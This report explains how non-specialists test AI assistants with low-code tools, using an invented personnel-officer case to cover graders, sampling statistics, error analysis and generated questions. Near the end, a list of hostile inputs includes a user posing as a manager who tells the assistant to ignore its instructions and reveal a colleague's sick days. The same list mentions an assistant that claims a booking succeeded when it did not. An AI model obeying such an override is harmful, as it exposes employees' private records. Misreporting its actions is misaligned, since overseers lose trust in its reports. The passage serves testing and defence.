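# How non-specialists test and change AI behaviour: tools, required expertise and overtrust

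## What non-specialists do when they test and change an AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material on request. Many of the people who now build, test and adjust them are not engineers. They use low-code platforms, which replace most or all of the programming with forms, menus and plain language. A non-specialist is anyone who tests or changes an AI system without training in machine learning or evaluation. Domain experts, who are trained in the field the system serves, are usually non-specialists in AI. Dietitians and teachers are examples.

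In this invented example, which uses real tools, a personnel officer at a company with offices in two countries wants an assistant to answer the questions about leave that colleagues keep asking her. Microsoft publishes a template for an assistant that answers policy questions from the company's own documents, cites the section it used and takes account of where the employee works. She connects it to the staff handbook and edits a page of instructions.

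The assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools (Weber, 2025, *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*). Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The officer edits only the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before each conversation, and does not change the parameters. In the prompt, she tells the assistant to answer only from the handbook and to name the section.

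Microsoft calls the result an agent, but researchers often use the word for something more active. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes systems that observe their surroundings, take an action such as running a command, check the outcome and repeat, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A handbook assistant is at the simple end of that range. One that also filed the leave request would be closer to what the paper describes.

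The officer tries five questions and likes the answers. For a more careful check, she writes forty questions with the replies she expects and saves them as a test set. A grader then checks the assistant's replies. A grader is any rule or model that marks an output as pass or fail or gives it a score. Some graders only look for a keyword. A model judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature, is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. To set one up with Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio*, a user describes the standard in ordinary language and lists the possible labels, each of which counts as a pass or a fail.

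Thirty-six of the forty pass. She reads the four failures, and in three of them the assistant has given someone in the smaller office the parental leave rules for head office. This is a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Error analysis would involve reading a larger sample of replies, noting what was wrong with each, and sorting the faults into types and counting them; OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) suggests 50 to 100 outputs. She adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ask which country the employee works in before answering anything about leave. Then she runs the same forty questions again to see what the change broke, which is a regression test. Thirty-eight pass. The parental leave answers are now right, but a question about the Christmas closure that used to pass now fails because the assistant replies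 by asking where the employee works.

None of this requires writing code. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the tests are in the same product as the assistant (Gilboa, 2026, *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available*). The difference between 38 and 36 is weaker evidence that the assistant has improved than it appears.

### Why the pass rate is hard to read

In principle, a tester can check most software by running it and comparing its output with the known correct result. Engineers call whatever determines pass or fail a test oracle. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that people who test language models often have no practical oracle.

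One reason is that the output varies. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next even if nobody has changed the system. The temperature setting controls how much chance is involved, and setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small and now old models by repeating identical requests. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer.

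A reply can change in wording and still get the same verdict, so scores vary less than wording does. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier work in which repeated runs at fixed settings shifted accuracy by a few points. On a forty-question test, though, a single question is worth two and a half points. Suppose the officer's assistant had an independent 90% chance of passing each question. It would average 36 passes, and two runs of the unchanged assistant would differ by two or more passes over half the time. This is a worst case, because in practice usually only a few questions have uncertain results and the rest are stable. Still, she learns more from reading the three replies that improved and the one that got worse than from the totals, because she can see why each changed.

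Employees can also type anything they like. Terragni's group measured how much wording matters using metamorphic testing, which doesn't require a known right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks for that effect. A paraphrase, for instance, should leave the answer unchanged. Across about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, the average failure rate was 18%. The researchers examined 937 of the reported failures by hand and judged about 62% of them genuine. Others were false alarms that arose in deciding whether two pieces of text amount to the same answer, because the paraphrase had shifted the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. If that sample was typical, the real failure rate was nearer 11%, and the models tested are now several generations old.

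The officer has that difficulty with every question that calls for more than a number. "What happens if I fall ill on holiday?" has dozens of good answers, and the best one for a manager may not suit a new recruit. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued". A check for exact wording would fail most of the good replies, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use language models as judges. But because the judge is also a language model, it can give a false pass, which is a bad output that a grader marks as good. False passes don't appear in the list of failures, so the officer will only find them if she also reads replies that passed.

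Ma and colleagues point out that applications like this assistant still consist largely of conventional code, so a conventional test can determine whether the handbook loads or a link opens. Such tests don't work for the language model itself, and there is no agreed way to decide when it has been tested enough. Programmers can measure the share of a conventional program's statements that their tests execute. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, and practitioners rely on their own judgement in each project.

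### Three kinds of knowledge

Judging the assistant takes knowledge of the field, of how AI systems fail, and of measurement. Some of the dispute about non-specialists probably comes from treating these as a single "expertise".

The officer knows the field, so she can see that a fluent answer about carrying over holiday is wrong for part-time staff, an error an engineer would most likely miss. OpenAI similarly advises businesses not to let technical teams decide on their own what best serves customers or a department such as HR.

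People can know their field well without knowing where a language model is likely to fail. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 educators in higher education who took an online course on AI and built 214 chatbots on Playlab, a no-code platform. Thirty-six of the bots reached outside users, and the researchers compared what the builders had tried on those bots with what the users later did. The builders had covered 91% of the routine kinds of use but much less of the adversarial use, which included fishing for answers, getting the bot to ghostwrite, and trying to talk it out of its rules. The researchers counted 23 pairings of a bot with an adversarial purpose, and the builders had tried six of them beforehand. Of the cases where a bot gave away answers it should have withheld, 92% involved bots whose system prompts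 already forbade direct answers, a rule the builders had seldom tried to break.

The sample of twenty-three is small, and a language model did most of the sorting, with the researchers checking a tenth by hand. The gap is still wide, and it appeared among people whose course had included a unit on evaluating AI output. Xiao and colleagues explain that a teacher who tests a tutoring bot naturally plays the cooperative student. The personnel officer would presumably play the honest employee likewise.

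Measurement is a discipline of its own, and an old one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as ideology or democracy. They take from that tradition a sequence of steps, which runs roughly as follows for the officer:

1. She starts with a loose idea, "gives good advice on leave".
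2. She narrows it to an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe: the reply states the right entitlement for that employee, cites the right section, and sends unusual cases to a person.
3. She builds the instruments, meaning the grading instructions and the rule that combines the marks into a score.
4. She applies them to a sample of questions, which should resemble what employees really ask.
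5. She asks whether the resulting number means what she wanted it to mean, and asks again whenever she uses the test for a new purpose.

Low-code platforms make the third and fourth steps quick, and a user can get a pass rate without doing the second step at all. Another reason Wallach and colleagues give for separating the definition from the instruments is that users, policymakers and members of an affected group can debate a definition written in plain words, whereas choices buried in scoring code are open mainly to engineers.

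A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how models fail but, in the view of Wallach and colleagues, have produced many tests of uncertain validity. The colleague who runs the officer's annual staff survey may understand sampling better than an AI engineer but know little about leave policy or language models. An evaluation specialist, who is trained to design tests of AI systems and interpret the results, should have the second and third kinds of knowledge but has no particular reason to know how holiday accrues for part-time staff.

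### From spreadsheets to prompts

People without a programmer's training were building software long before language models, most of them with spreadsheets. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas. A mistake in one such formula cost a Texas oil firm millions of dollars in an acquisition.

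Ko and colleagues define end-user programming as programming mainly for one's own use, regardless of experience. A veteran developer who writes a throwaway script is therefore doing end-user programming. When other people will use the program, its author has to plan for needs unlike their own, and testing matters more. By that definition, the personnel officer is not an end-user programmer, because she is building something for the whole workforce. She is doing this as a professional would, but without the training.

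Machine learning took longer to reach non-specialists. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) recounts how biochemists who wanted a taxonomy of proteins had to meet machine-learning practitioners, criticise the latest grouping, and wait until the next meeting to see a new one. Interactive machine learning removed this wait. In Crayons, which Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, a user with no machine-learning background brushed over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background, saw at once how the system divided the whole image, and corrected its mistakes. People could steer such a system by trial and error with little effort. Students who used a system called Wekinator to train musical instruments to respond to gestures also sometimes changed their own goals to fit what the system could learn. Research on graders describes a related effect called criteria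 drift, in which a person's standards change as they grade outputs against them.

Automated model-building tools removed more of the technical work by choosing and tuning a learning algorithm for the user. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Machine Teaching* for a broader separation between teaching a system and knowing how its algorithms work, which would allow far more people to teach AI systems.

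With prompting, the user need not train anything. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) sets it beside labelling examples and writing rules as a third way for ordinary users to tell a system what they want. Low-code products then put the prompt inside a larger kit. *LLM Chatbot-Creation Approaches* (2025) lists conversation flows that users assemble by dragging blocks, tools for managing prompts, and answers from uploaded documents. The work can go quickly. Weber asked industrial engineering students, few of whom rated their coding as good, to build a small web survey with an AI assistant, and 24 of 33 reported success. (They judged their own results, and the study was about building the thing, with no measure of how well they tested it.)

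Testing has not become easier at the same rate, and in one respect it is harder. A faulty spreadsheet formula stays in its cell, where someone can inspect it, and gives the same wrong answer every time. Crayons showed its user the whole image, including the mistakes. But a person who writes a system prompt sees replies only to the questions she thought to ask. *Botender* (2025), a study of communities designing AI agents together, cites a common finding from earlier research that people without AI expertise keep refining a prompt for the one situation they have in mind and overlook how the edits affect other situations. The officer's Christmas question is a mild example, and she caught the problem only because that question happened to be among the forty she tested.

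### Where opinion divides

There are four views on how far people like the officer should do this work themselves. The first is that people who know the field should do it, because only they can tell a good answer from a plausible one and the platforms now handle the rest. The second is that testing needs specialist training, because knowing leave policy doesn't teach someone to find hidden failures or read a score correctly. The third is that easy tools lead to overtrust, which is more confidence in a system or a test result than the evidence available to the user supports. Microsoft itself describes makers whose confidence grows after a few test prompts and some promising answers. The fourth is that the work should be divided. OpenAI, for example, advises that domain experts and technical staff share ownership of the tests, and that the experts regularly audit the automated graders.

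These views overlap, and someone could hold the third together with any of the others. They differ on questions that are at least partly empirical: whether non-specialists find the failures that matter, whether they can tell when an automated grader is wrong, whether their changes do damage they don't notice, and which parts of the job require a specialist. They also differ on whether better-designed tools could keep a user's confidence in line with the evidence.

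## The case for letting people who know the work do the testing

People who want domain experts to run the tests argue that a bad answer often looks fine to anyone outside the field. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* illustrates this with two invented professionals. Dr Sharma, a family physician in Mumbai, tells a chatbot about a middle-aged woman with painful joints, fatigue and slight hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation, but the woman eats well and has good hygiene. Dr Sharma wonders why it didn't suggest the autoimmune conditions that are more typical at that age. Peter, who teaches seventh grade in rural Montana, asks his district's AI assistant for a biology lesson plan, and it suggests rote memorisation and trips to zoos hours away.

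Both can see what is wrong, but neither has a way to get that knowledge into the model's development. A less sceptical doctor might order needless tests. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, concludes that "AI companies can't test whether AI works for every Mumbai clinic or Montana classroom", and that doctors and teachers should have the means to test it themselves.

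The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* separates tests of raw capability, such as coding, and risk, such as misuse, from contextual tests, which measure how a model performs in one field or culture. The organisation argues that contextual tests lag behind because no single body is in a position to write them. AI companies can't cover every field in every country, outside evaluators measure what a client hires them to measure, and academic tests go out of date. Meanwhile, activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without a partisan tilt, and domestic violence support networks in Mexico want to know whether one can sustain counselling in Spanish.

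Microsoft makes a commercial version of the same case. Testing an organisation's own rules requires knowledge of the organisation, and Microsoft says these tests are the ones most often missing from systems already in use. At its 2026 Ignite conference, the company claimed more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its platform for managing them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). If only engineers could test them, most would presumably go into use untested.

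These points make a better argument than "the expert knows best". Even if the personnel officer isn't good at testing, her forty questions are useful if they catch something nobody else was going to look for. The argument depends on how often the alternative is no test at all, and neither Microsoft nor the Collective Intelligence Project gives a figure for that.

### Testing an assistant in Copilot Studio

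The argument also needs tools that a domain expert can use without help. Microsoft's Agent Evaluation, a set of testing screens inside Copilot Studio, has been generally available since 31 March 2026. The officer would start by creating a test set, and she has several ways to do it:

- She can type questions by hand, or upload a spreadsheet with columns for the question, the expected response and the grading method.
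- She can reuse whatever she last typed into the test chat, the window in which makers try out an assistant.
- Once colleagues are using the assistant, she can take questions from their real conversations, which Copilot Studio groups by theme.
- She can have a language model write the questions. Gilboa describes a quick set of 10, based on the assistant's description, instructions and capabilities, and a full set of up to 100, based on its documents or topics.

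Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* says a set can hold at most 100 cases and warns that questions generated from the assistant's own material are not good at finding gaps in that material. This matters to the argument from local knowledge because most makers rely primarily on generated data, according to the company's data scientists in *Who evaluates the evaluators* (2026). They add that many makers can't see their assistant's real conversations because of compliance rules or company policy. If the officer accepts a hundred generated questions without editing them, the choice of questions reflects very little of what she knows about leave.

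She also picks a user account for the test to run under. In a company with two offices, she can put the same questions to the assistant as an employee of each. But the generated questions and results can contain sensitive information that the account has access to, and Microsoft notes that every maker with access to the test set will be able to see it. A personnel officer's own account may have access to salary and sickness records, so she would do better to test with one that has only an ordinary employee's access.

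Next she chooses graders. Microsoft sorts them into four layers.

| Layer | What the graders check | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Whether the reply is relevant, complete and supported by the assistant's sources | Microsoft, with no setup by the maker |
| Configured | Whether the reply matches an expected answer in meaning, wording or keywords, or whether the assistant used the expected tool | The maker, who supplies the answer, keywords or tool |
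| Domain | Whether the reply follows the organisation's own rules and policies | The maker, in written instructions and labels |
| Behavioural and guardrail | Whether the assistant stays within its limits, recognises sensitive cases and behaves the same when the wording changes | The maker, in written instructions and labels |

The officer's parental leave failures show why the choice of grader matters. The assistant gave someone in the smaller office the head office rules. A foundation grader could well pass that reply, because it addresses the question, covers it fully and comes straight from the handbook. A configured grader that compares the reply's meaning with an expected answer should catch the error, provided the officer wrote down the right entitlement for that office. This example supports the argument from local knowledge, because the expected answer has to come from someone who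 knows the policy.

The behavioural layer needs more caution. Microsoft presents it as the answer to regulators and compliance officers who ask whether an assistant will behave responsibly. But Microsoft states in the product documentation that Agent Evaluation measures correctness and performance, not ethics or safety problems. An assistant might pass every test and still give an inappropriate answer, so the company tells customers to keep their content filters and separate reviews. A maker who reads only the product blog could easily miss this.

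When the run finishes, the officer sees a table with a row for each question and a column for each grader, and a panel with the overall scores. She can open a row to see the full reply, each grader's verdict and explanation, the expected answer if she wrote one, and the documents the assistant drew on. For the parental leave questions, she could see that the assistant had opened the wrong chapter. Copilot Studio also records which test set she ran, under which account and when. It keeps results for 89 days, so she has to export them to compare this year's handbook with last year's.

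After she changes the system prompt, she runs the saved set again. Microsoft's *New and improved* describes a preview feature that compares versions of an assistant side by side. It would have shown the new reply to her Christmas question next to the earlier one, which passed. Makers can also mark a grader's verdict with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft says its team uses this feedback to refine its evaluation models, so a thumbs down may not correct the officer's own results.

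Microsoft has kept adding to the product. D365Hub's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice of an optional setting, due on the same day as the general release, that grades every exchange in the test chat for general quality while the maker is still trying things out. Tests of whole conversations entered public preview that day, and Microsoft planned their general release for June 2026. The officer can use these tests because her revised assistant asks which country the employee works in, and a test that stops after one reply can't show whether it gets the Christmas closure right after the employee answers.

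itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* carries another Microsoft notice, of a preview due on 31 May 2026, for grading the record of what an automated workflow did without running it again. If the assistant also filed leave requests, this would spare her from filing forty false ones each time she tested it. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed larger test sets, comparison of runs and traces of the assistant's reasoning as still in development, with release due in September.

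### A grader for a personnel assistant

To show what a domain expert can write, Microsoft publishes a custom grader for a personnel assistant, which comes close to the officer's own case. The grader's instructions come to this:

1. The reply uses neutral, professional language.
2. It describes processes and who is responsible for what, and doesn't give advice, recommendations or guarantees.
3. It doesn't speculate about promotions, disciplinary action or legal consequences.
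4. It doesn't ask for, guess at or expand on private information beyond what the employee has shared.
5. If a reply breaks several rules, the grader applies the label for the most severe breach, in the order privacy, speculation, advice.

The grader gives each reply one of five labels.

| Label | Result | The kind of reply it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Pass | Explains that HR normally reviews concerns about behaviour before deciding what to do |
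| Speculative | Fail | Predicts that the manager will probably face disciplinary action |
| Advisory framing | Fail | Tells the employee to file a formal complaint immediately |
| Privacy violation | Fail | Asks whether the situation involves a medical condition |
| Unprofessional tone | Fail | Describes the HR process in loose, chatty language |

This is a fairly clear example of local knowledge. A trade union might well want the assistant on its advice line to tell a member to file a complaint, but the same sentence is wrong here. An AI company could not settle this with a general test, because the right answer depends on whom the assistant works for.

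The example also shows how a page of plain English can go wrong. The order of severity leaves out tone, one of the four failing labels, so a grader could give either label to a flippant reply that also gives advice, and might not choose the same one every time. This wouldn't change the pass rate, since both labels count as failures, but it would change the officer's tally of failure types.

Giving each reply a single label can also hide a failure when the reply contains two. Suppose the assistant writes, "You should file a complaint today, and your manager will probably lose his job." Speculation outranks advice, so the grader labels the reply speculative and doesn't count the advice. If the officer then edits the system prompt and stops the speculation, the advice will appear in the next run as a new failure. She could easily conclude that her edit caused it, even though the assistant is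 giving no more advice than before. Separate graders for advice and speculation would avoid this, and Copilot Studio allows several graders in one run.

None of the five rules covers whether a reply is true. A polite, impersonal but wrong account of parental leave would probably be labelled compliant, so the officer still needs a grader that compares replies with her expected answers. Microsoft reports accuracy above 98% for custom graders with clear instructions and well-separated labels. It tells makers to put their effort into writing these and to test a grader before relying on it.

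Other tools help with parts of that work. Yan's *AlignEval* presents an app for building a model judge, with sample data for people who want to try it first. He made it after about a year of working on tests for particular products, and he complains that such tests are painful to build and that most teams get them wrong. For the earlier step of planning, skills.sh offers *eval-suite-planner*, a set of instructions based on Microsoft's guidance that an AI agent follows to turn a plain-English description of an assistant into a test plan. The plan covers which scenarios to build, which grading methods to use and how to tell when the testing is finished. This could prompt the officer to define good advice on leave before she starts counting passes. Because a language model would write the plan, she would still have to correct its account of what matters in a leave assistant.

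### Weval and the public test

Copilot Studio is for testing an assistant that the maker controls, but Dr Sharma and Peter use systems that somebody else built. For people like them, the Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a free and open platform where an expert can write a test, run it on many popular language models and publish the results.

Weval calls each test a blueprint, which contains the prompts, the models to test and the criteria for a good reply. Dr Sharma's blueprint might describe her patient and list two criteria: the reply should raise autoimmune disease as a possibility, and it should not assume malnutrition in a patient who eats well. She could give the first criterion more weight if she thought missing it was the worse mistake. A model judge marks replies against criteria that depend on meaning, and text matching checks those that depend on a particular word. Weval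 can also measure how close each reply comes to an ideal answer she has written. The score allows partial credit, which suits a diagnosis better than pass or fail.

For experts who don't program, Weval recommends Sandbox Studio, an editor on its website. The expert builds the blueprint there, tries it on live models for free, and then proposes it for the public library through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Weval's software periodically runs blueprints that are new or due for another run and posts the results on a public dashboard. Repeated runs can show that a model has become worse at the expert's task after an update.

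Anyone may copy a blueprint in Weval's public library. An expert who wanted to keep her questions private could run her own copy of Weval, but she would have to install software, arrange paid access to the models and type commands. A clinic whose best test cases come from real patients would probably need an engineer.

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes a test run before Sri Lanka's local elections that year. The organisation worked with Factum and grassroots civil society groups to test models on practical questions that voters might ask. Most models gave generic, irrelevant replies, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. This is the review's clearest support for the claim that general-purpose testing leaves gaps, though the review gives neither scores for this test nor the number of models tested.

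In India, a group called SimPPL used Weval to test AI advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. The test covered accuracy, language quality and safety. The review reports that the work highlighted risks but doesn't include results for any model. Mental health professionals and the Human Line Project helped write another test, on suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms.

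A test of political bias in the United States drew on local knowledge other than professional expertise. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that no expert panel could define bias in a way all sides would accept, so it brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. Their deliberation produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% consensus across the groups on what counts as bias.

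Unlike a doctor working alone, each of these projects had help from at least one organisation, and often several, to recruit people, review the questions or run the process. The projects are good evidence that domain knowledge can improve a test, but much weaker evidence that a domain expert can produce a good test unaided.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

Some independent evidence supports the idea that people in a field know what ordinary use looks like. Xiao and colleagues found that educators anticipated most routine uses of their chatbots but far fewer of the attempts to trick the chatbots, so the evidence covers only part of what a tester needs to find.

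AI companies clearly can't write a test for every clinic, but they can pay for local knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project is itself working with Anthropic and Karya, which has workers across India, on tests of legal and agricultural advice there. Samiksha, a related project with Karya and Microsoft Research, gathered more than 25,000 queries in 11 Indian languages and over 100,000 gradings by hand. Paid workers wrote and judged the queries, with experts overseeing them. The shortage of tests for particular settings is therefore a reason to involve people who know the work, but not necessarily to have them run the tests themselves.

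The only support for the claims about influence is the organisation's own account. The organisation says that Weval's tests affected how AI companies tuned their models and planned releases, but it names no model that changed. It also says the tests consistently found failures that conventional methods miss. Establishing that would require running both kinds of test on the same models, and the review reports no such comparison.

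Microsoft gives more detail about how it tests its graders. It says its data scientists generate good replies, damage some of them in known ways, and measure how often a grader flags the damaged replies and how often it accepts the intact ones. The method is sound within its limits, since the testers know which replies are bad. But Microsoft publishes neither rate, and its tests don't show whether a grader that the officer wrote yesterday works. She would have to damage some good replies herself and see whether her grader flagged them.

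This view depends mainly on the claim that a domain expert with a low-code platform will find the failures that matter. A fairly direct test would be to give the same assistant to a personnel officer with Copilot Studio and to an evaluation specialist who has never worked in personnel, then compare what each finds. Neither Microsoft nor the Collective Intelligence Project reports having tried this.

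## The case that testing needs specialist training

Copilot Studio will run the personnel officer's test and give her a pass rate. People who think testing requires training doubt that she will know which questions to include or what the pass rate means.

Companies full of engineers make the same mistake. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes a client who proudly showed him a dashboard of general-purpose scores. Husain, a consultant who says he has helped more than 30 companies build AI products, has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in "helpfulness" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. He calls this the "tools trap", the belief that the right tool or framework will solve the problem.

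He thinks domain experts like the officer should write prompts themselves, and that having engineers turn an expert's slides into a prompt only adds friction. He complains that most teams, engineers included, never find out how their own product fails.

### Error analysis

Husain teaches a course on testing AI products with Shreya Shankar, and its central method is error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, borrow the procedure from qualitative research. The officer would follow it roughly like this:

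1. She collects about 100 real conversations that cover both offices and many kinds of question. Each comes with its trace, the full record of what the assistant did, including the passages it looked up.
2. She reads at least the first 30 without any AI suggestions and writes a free note on whatever is wrong. If several things went wrong in one conversation she can note only the first, because early mistakes often cause later ones.
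3. She groups the notes into failure modes. "Gave head office's bank holidays" and "gave head office's parental leave" both become "wrong country".
4. She counts the conversations in each group.
5. She carries on reading until new conversations stop adding failure modes or changing the ones she has.
6. She fixes what she can in the system prompt, and writes graders for the important failures that remain.

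Low-code platforms make it tempting to start with graders, which are step six. Husain and Shankar put them last partly because reviewers who begin with a list of criteria tend to overlook anything that isn't on it. Their *AI Evals*, a set of questions and answers from the course, gives the example of a support assistant that passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires. A reviewer may have to read several of the conversations to notice how much this frustrates customers.

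Building graders also takes work. For a model judge, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends collecting 100 to 200 examples of each failure mode, with a trusted expert's verdict on each example. That is too much work to repeat for a dozen failure modes, so the officer can use the counts from step four to help decide which ones justify it.

Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The founder's team built a simple screen that showed each conversation next to a space for notes. After reading dozens of conversations, they saw that the assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when people said things like "two weeks from now". They wrote tests for those errors and raised the success rate on dates to 95%. They probably wouldn't have found the date problem from a general helpfulness score. Three kinds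 of problem made up more than 60% of all the problems they found. But this is one company, described by its own consultant, who doesn't say how many requests the percentages are based on.

The first step can be the hardest, because makers often lack access to real conversations, and questions about leave can touch on illness or family trouble. *AI Evals* recommends looking for real conversations that someone has permission to read, and using invented ones only as a last resort. The personnel officer may be the only person with that permission, which is a practical reason for her to do the reading even if a specialist would do it better.

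### What ten passes out of ten can show

Suppose the assistant fails on a fraction p of the questions that employees ask. If the officer draws n of those questions at random, the chance that the assistant passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. She wants to know how high p could be before a clean result becomes implausible. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5%, the usual convention, and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

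If an assistant passes all ten questions in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. An assistant that fails on a quarter of what employees ask would pass all ten about one time in twenty. For an assistant that passes all of a hundred questions, the bound is about 3%.

| Random questions, all passed | Failure rate the result can't rule out (95% upper bound) | Chance that a sample this size includes a fault that affects 1 conversation in 50 |
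|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 40 | 7% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99% |

The officer liked the answers to her first five questions, which was very weak evidence. The last column shows why Husain and Shankar ask for about 100 conversations as a rule of thumb. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), a set of notes on their teaching, records the advice that 10 to 15 won't be enough. A fault that affects one conversation in fifty could reach an employee every week in a busy department, but the officer would probably miss it in a sample of ten.

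The bounds assume that the grader marked every reply correctly, that the questions are independent, and that they are a random sample of what employees ask. Ten rewordings of one question about carrying over holiday are closer to one independent question than to ten. The officer made up her forty questions, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, 38 passes out of 40 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%, three times the 5% she saw. She also edited the system prompt after reading the results for those questions, so her second score on them probably overstates how well the assistant performs.

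Sampling affects error analysis too. Husain and Shankar now suggest that an AI agent sort the conversations into clusters and pick a varied set to read. This is a good way to find rare failures, but if the agent deliberately picks unusual conversations, the officer can no longer tell from her counts how common each failure is. *AI Evals* advises keeping some randomly chosen conversations in every batch, so that reviewers can find failures nobody thought to search for. The officer could also count the failures in the random conversations separately to estimate how often each one happens.

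### Why generated questions break the arithmetic

Suppose the officer relies on the quick set of ten questions that Copilot Studio generates. If the assistant's description mentions annual, sick and parental leave, the questions will mostly be about those, but employees will also ask about jury service and when they get paid. Passing all ten therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of question a language model writes from that description, and the failure rate on employees' questions could be well above that limit.

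Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated test questions with students' own questions on a chatbot that serves students at a Warsaw university faculty. They generated 1,851 questions from the chatbot's documents with a Google tool on its default settings. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know, and got 322 questions from 89 people. Across three versions of the chatbot's search, the right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions.

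Even the lower figure leaves out 157 of the students' 322 questions, about half, because no single page could answer them. These questions were too vague or needed live or personal information. The generated set had no such questions, since every one came from a page. A generated test therefore can't show whether an assistant admits that it doesn't know.

The generated test was misleading despite its size. If its 1,851 questions had been a random sample of what students ask, the best version's true score would very likely have been within 1.5 percentage points of 90%. On the students' own questions, that version scored 53%. It took eight times as long as the fastest version and did no better on real questions, so a team that relied on the generated test would have chosen a slower chatbot with no benefit to students.

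The study covers one faculty, and its real questions are those students remembered for a survey. It tested the search but didn't grade the final answers. Still, the gap is very large. A short description also gives a question writer less information than a whole set of documents, so questions written from a description are unlikely to be more representative.

The officer can't fix this by subtracting a few points from the score, because the score can also be too low. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish national encyclopedia, which can look up a query as typed or, more slowly, have a language model expand it first. Tests with generated queries suggested that over 90% of searches needed the expansion. On 1,000 real queries, the search found sources for 72% without it, so the generated queries had made the simpler search look worse than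 it was.

Better ways to generate test questions help with part of the problem. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), experts compared carefully generated searches for scientific papers with searches that people had written. They judged 78% of the pairs a tie and split the rest almost evenly between the two. Husain also recommends generated questions for products that have no users yet. The team lists the features, situations and kinds of user that matter, then has a language model write questions for each combination.

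But a set of realistic questions can still have the wrong proportions. At the Warsaw faculty, 27% of the students' questions were about class schedules, compared with 8% of the generated ones. *AI Evals* warns that invented data can't show how common a failure is. A failure on a generated question still proves that the fault exists, so the officer can use these questions to look for faults as long as she doesn't treat the pass rate as a forecast.

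According to Wallach and colleagues, the tester must decide which population she wants to know about before collecting any data. Ordinary use and hostile use are different populations, and a score for one is weak evidence about the other. Before launch, there are no user conversations to sample. Using conversations from another assistant doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received.

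Unlike an outside specialist, the officer has been getting colleagues' questions about leave for years, and many of them are probably still in her inbox. People write more fully to a colleague than to a chatbot, so the inbox isn't a perfect sample either. But it would give her a better idea of which subjects come up, and how often, than questions written from the assistant's description.

### Failures a newcomer may not test for

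People naturally try an assistant by typing one polite, complete question, once, and reading the reply. Some failures rarely appear this way, and a tester has to know about them to look for them.

- Variation between runs: the assistant gets a question about part-time holiday wrong one time in five. A single run will show a pass 80% of the time. Even after five runs, there is a one-in-three chance that the officer has never seen it fail.
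- Sensitivity to wording: she tests "How many days can a part-time employee carry over?" and a colleague types "carryover pt". OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives the similar case of a customer who types only "returns".
- Long conversations: an employee says at the start that he works in the smaller office, asks about six other things, and then gets the head office rules on parental leave. Each question might pass if she tested it separately with the office stated.
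- Hostile inputs: someone claims to be a manager and tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and list a colleague's sick days.
- Wrong tool use behind a correct-looking answer: a version that can file leave requests replies that it has booked the first week of August, but it has filed the second week, or the request never went through. A grader that reads only the reply will pass it.

For the last of these, the officer has to check the leave system itself. Similarly, *AI Evals* describes checking whether an assistant that cancels orders picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer.

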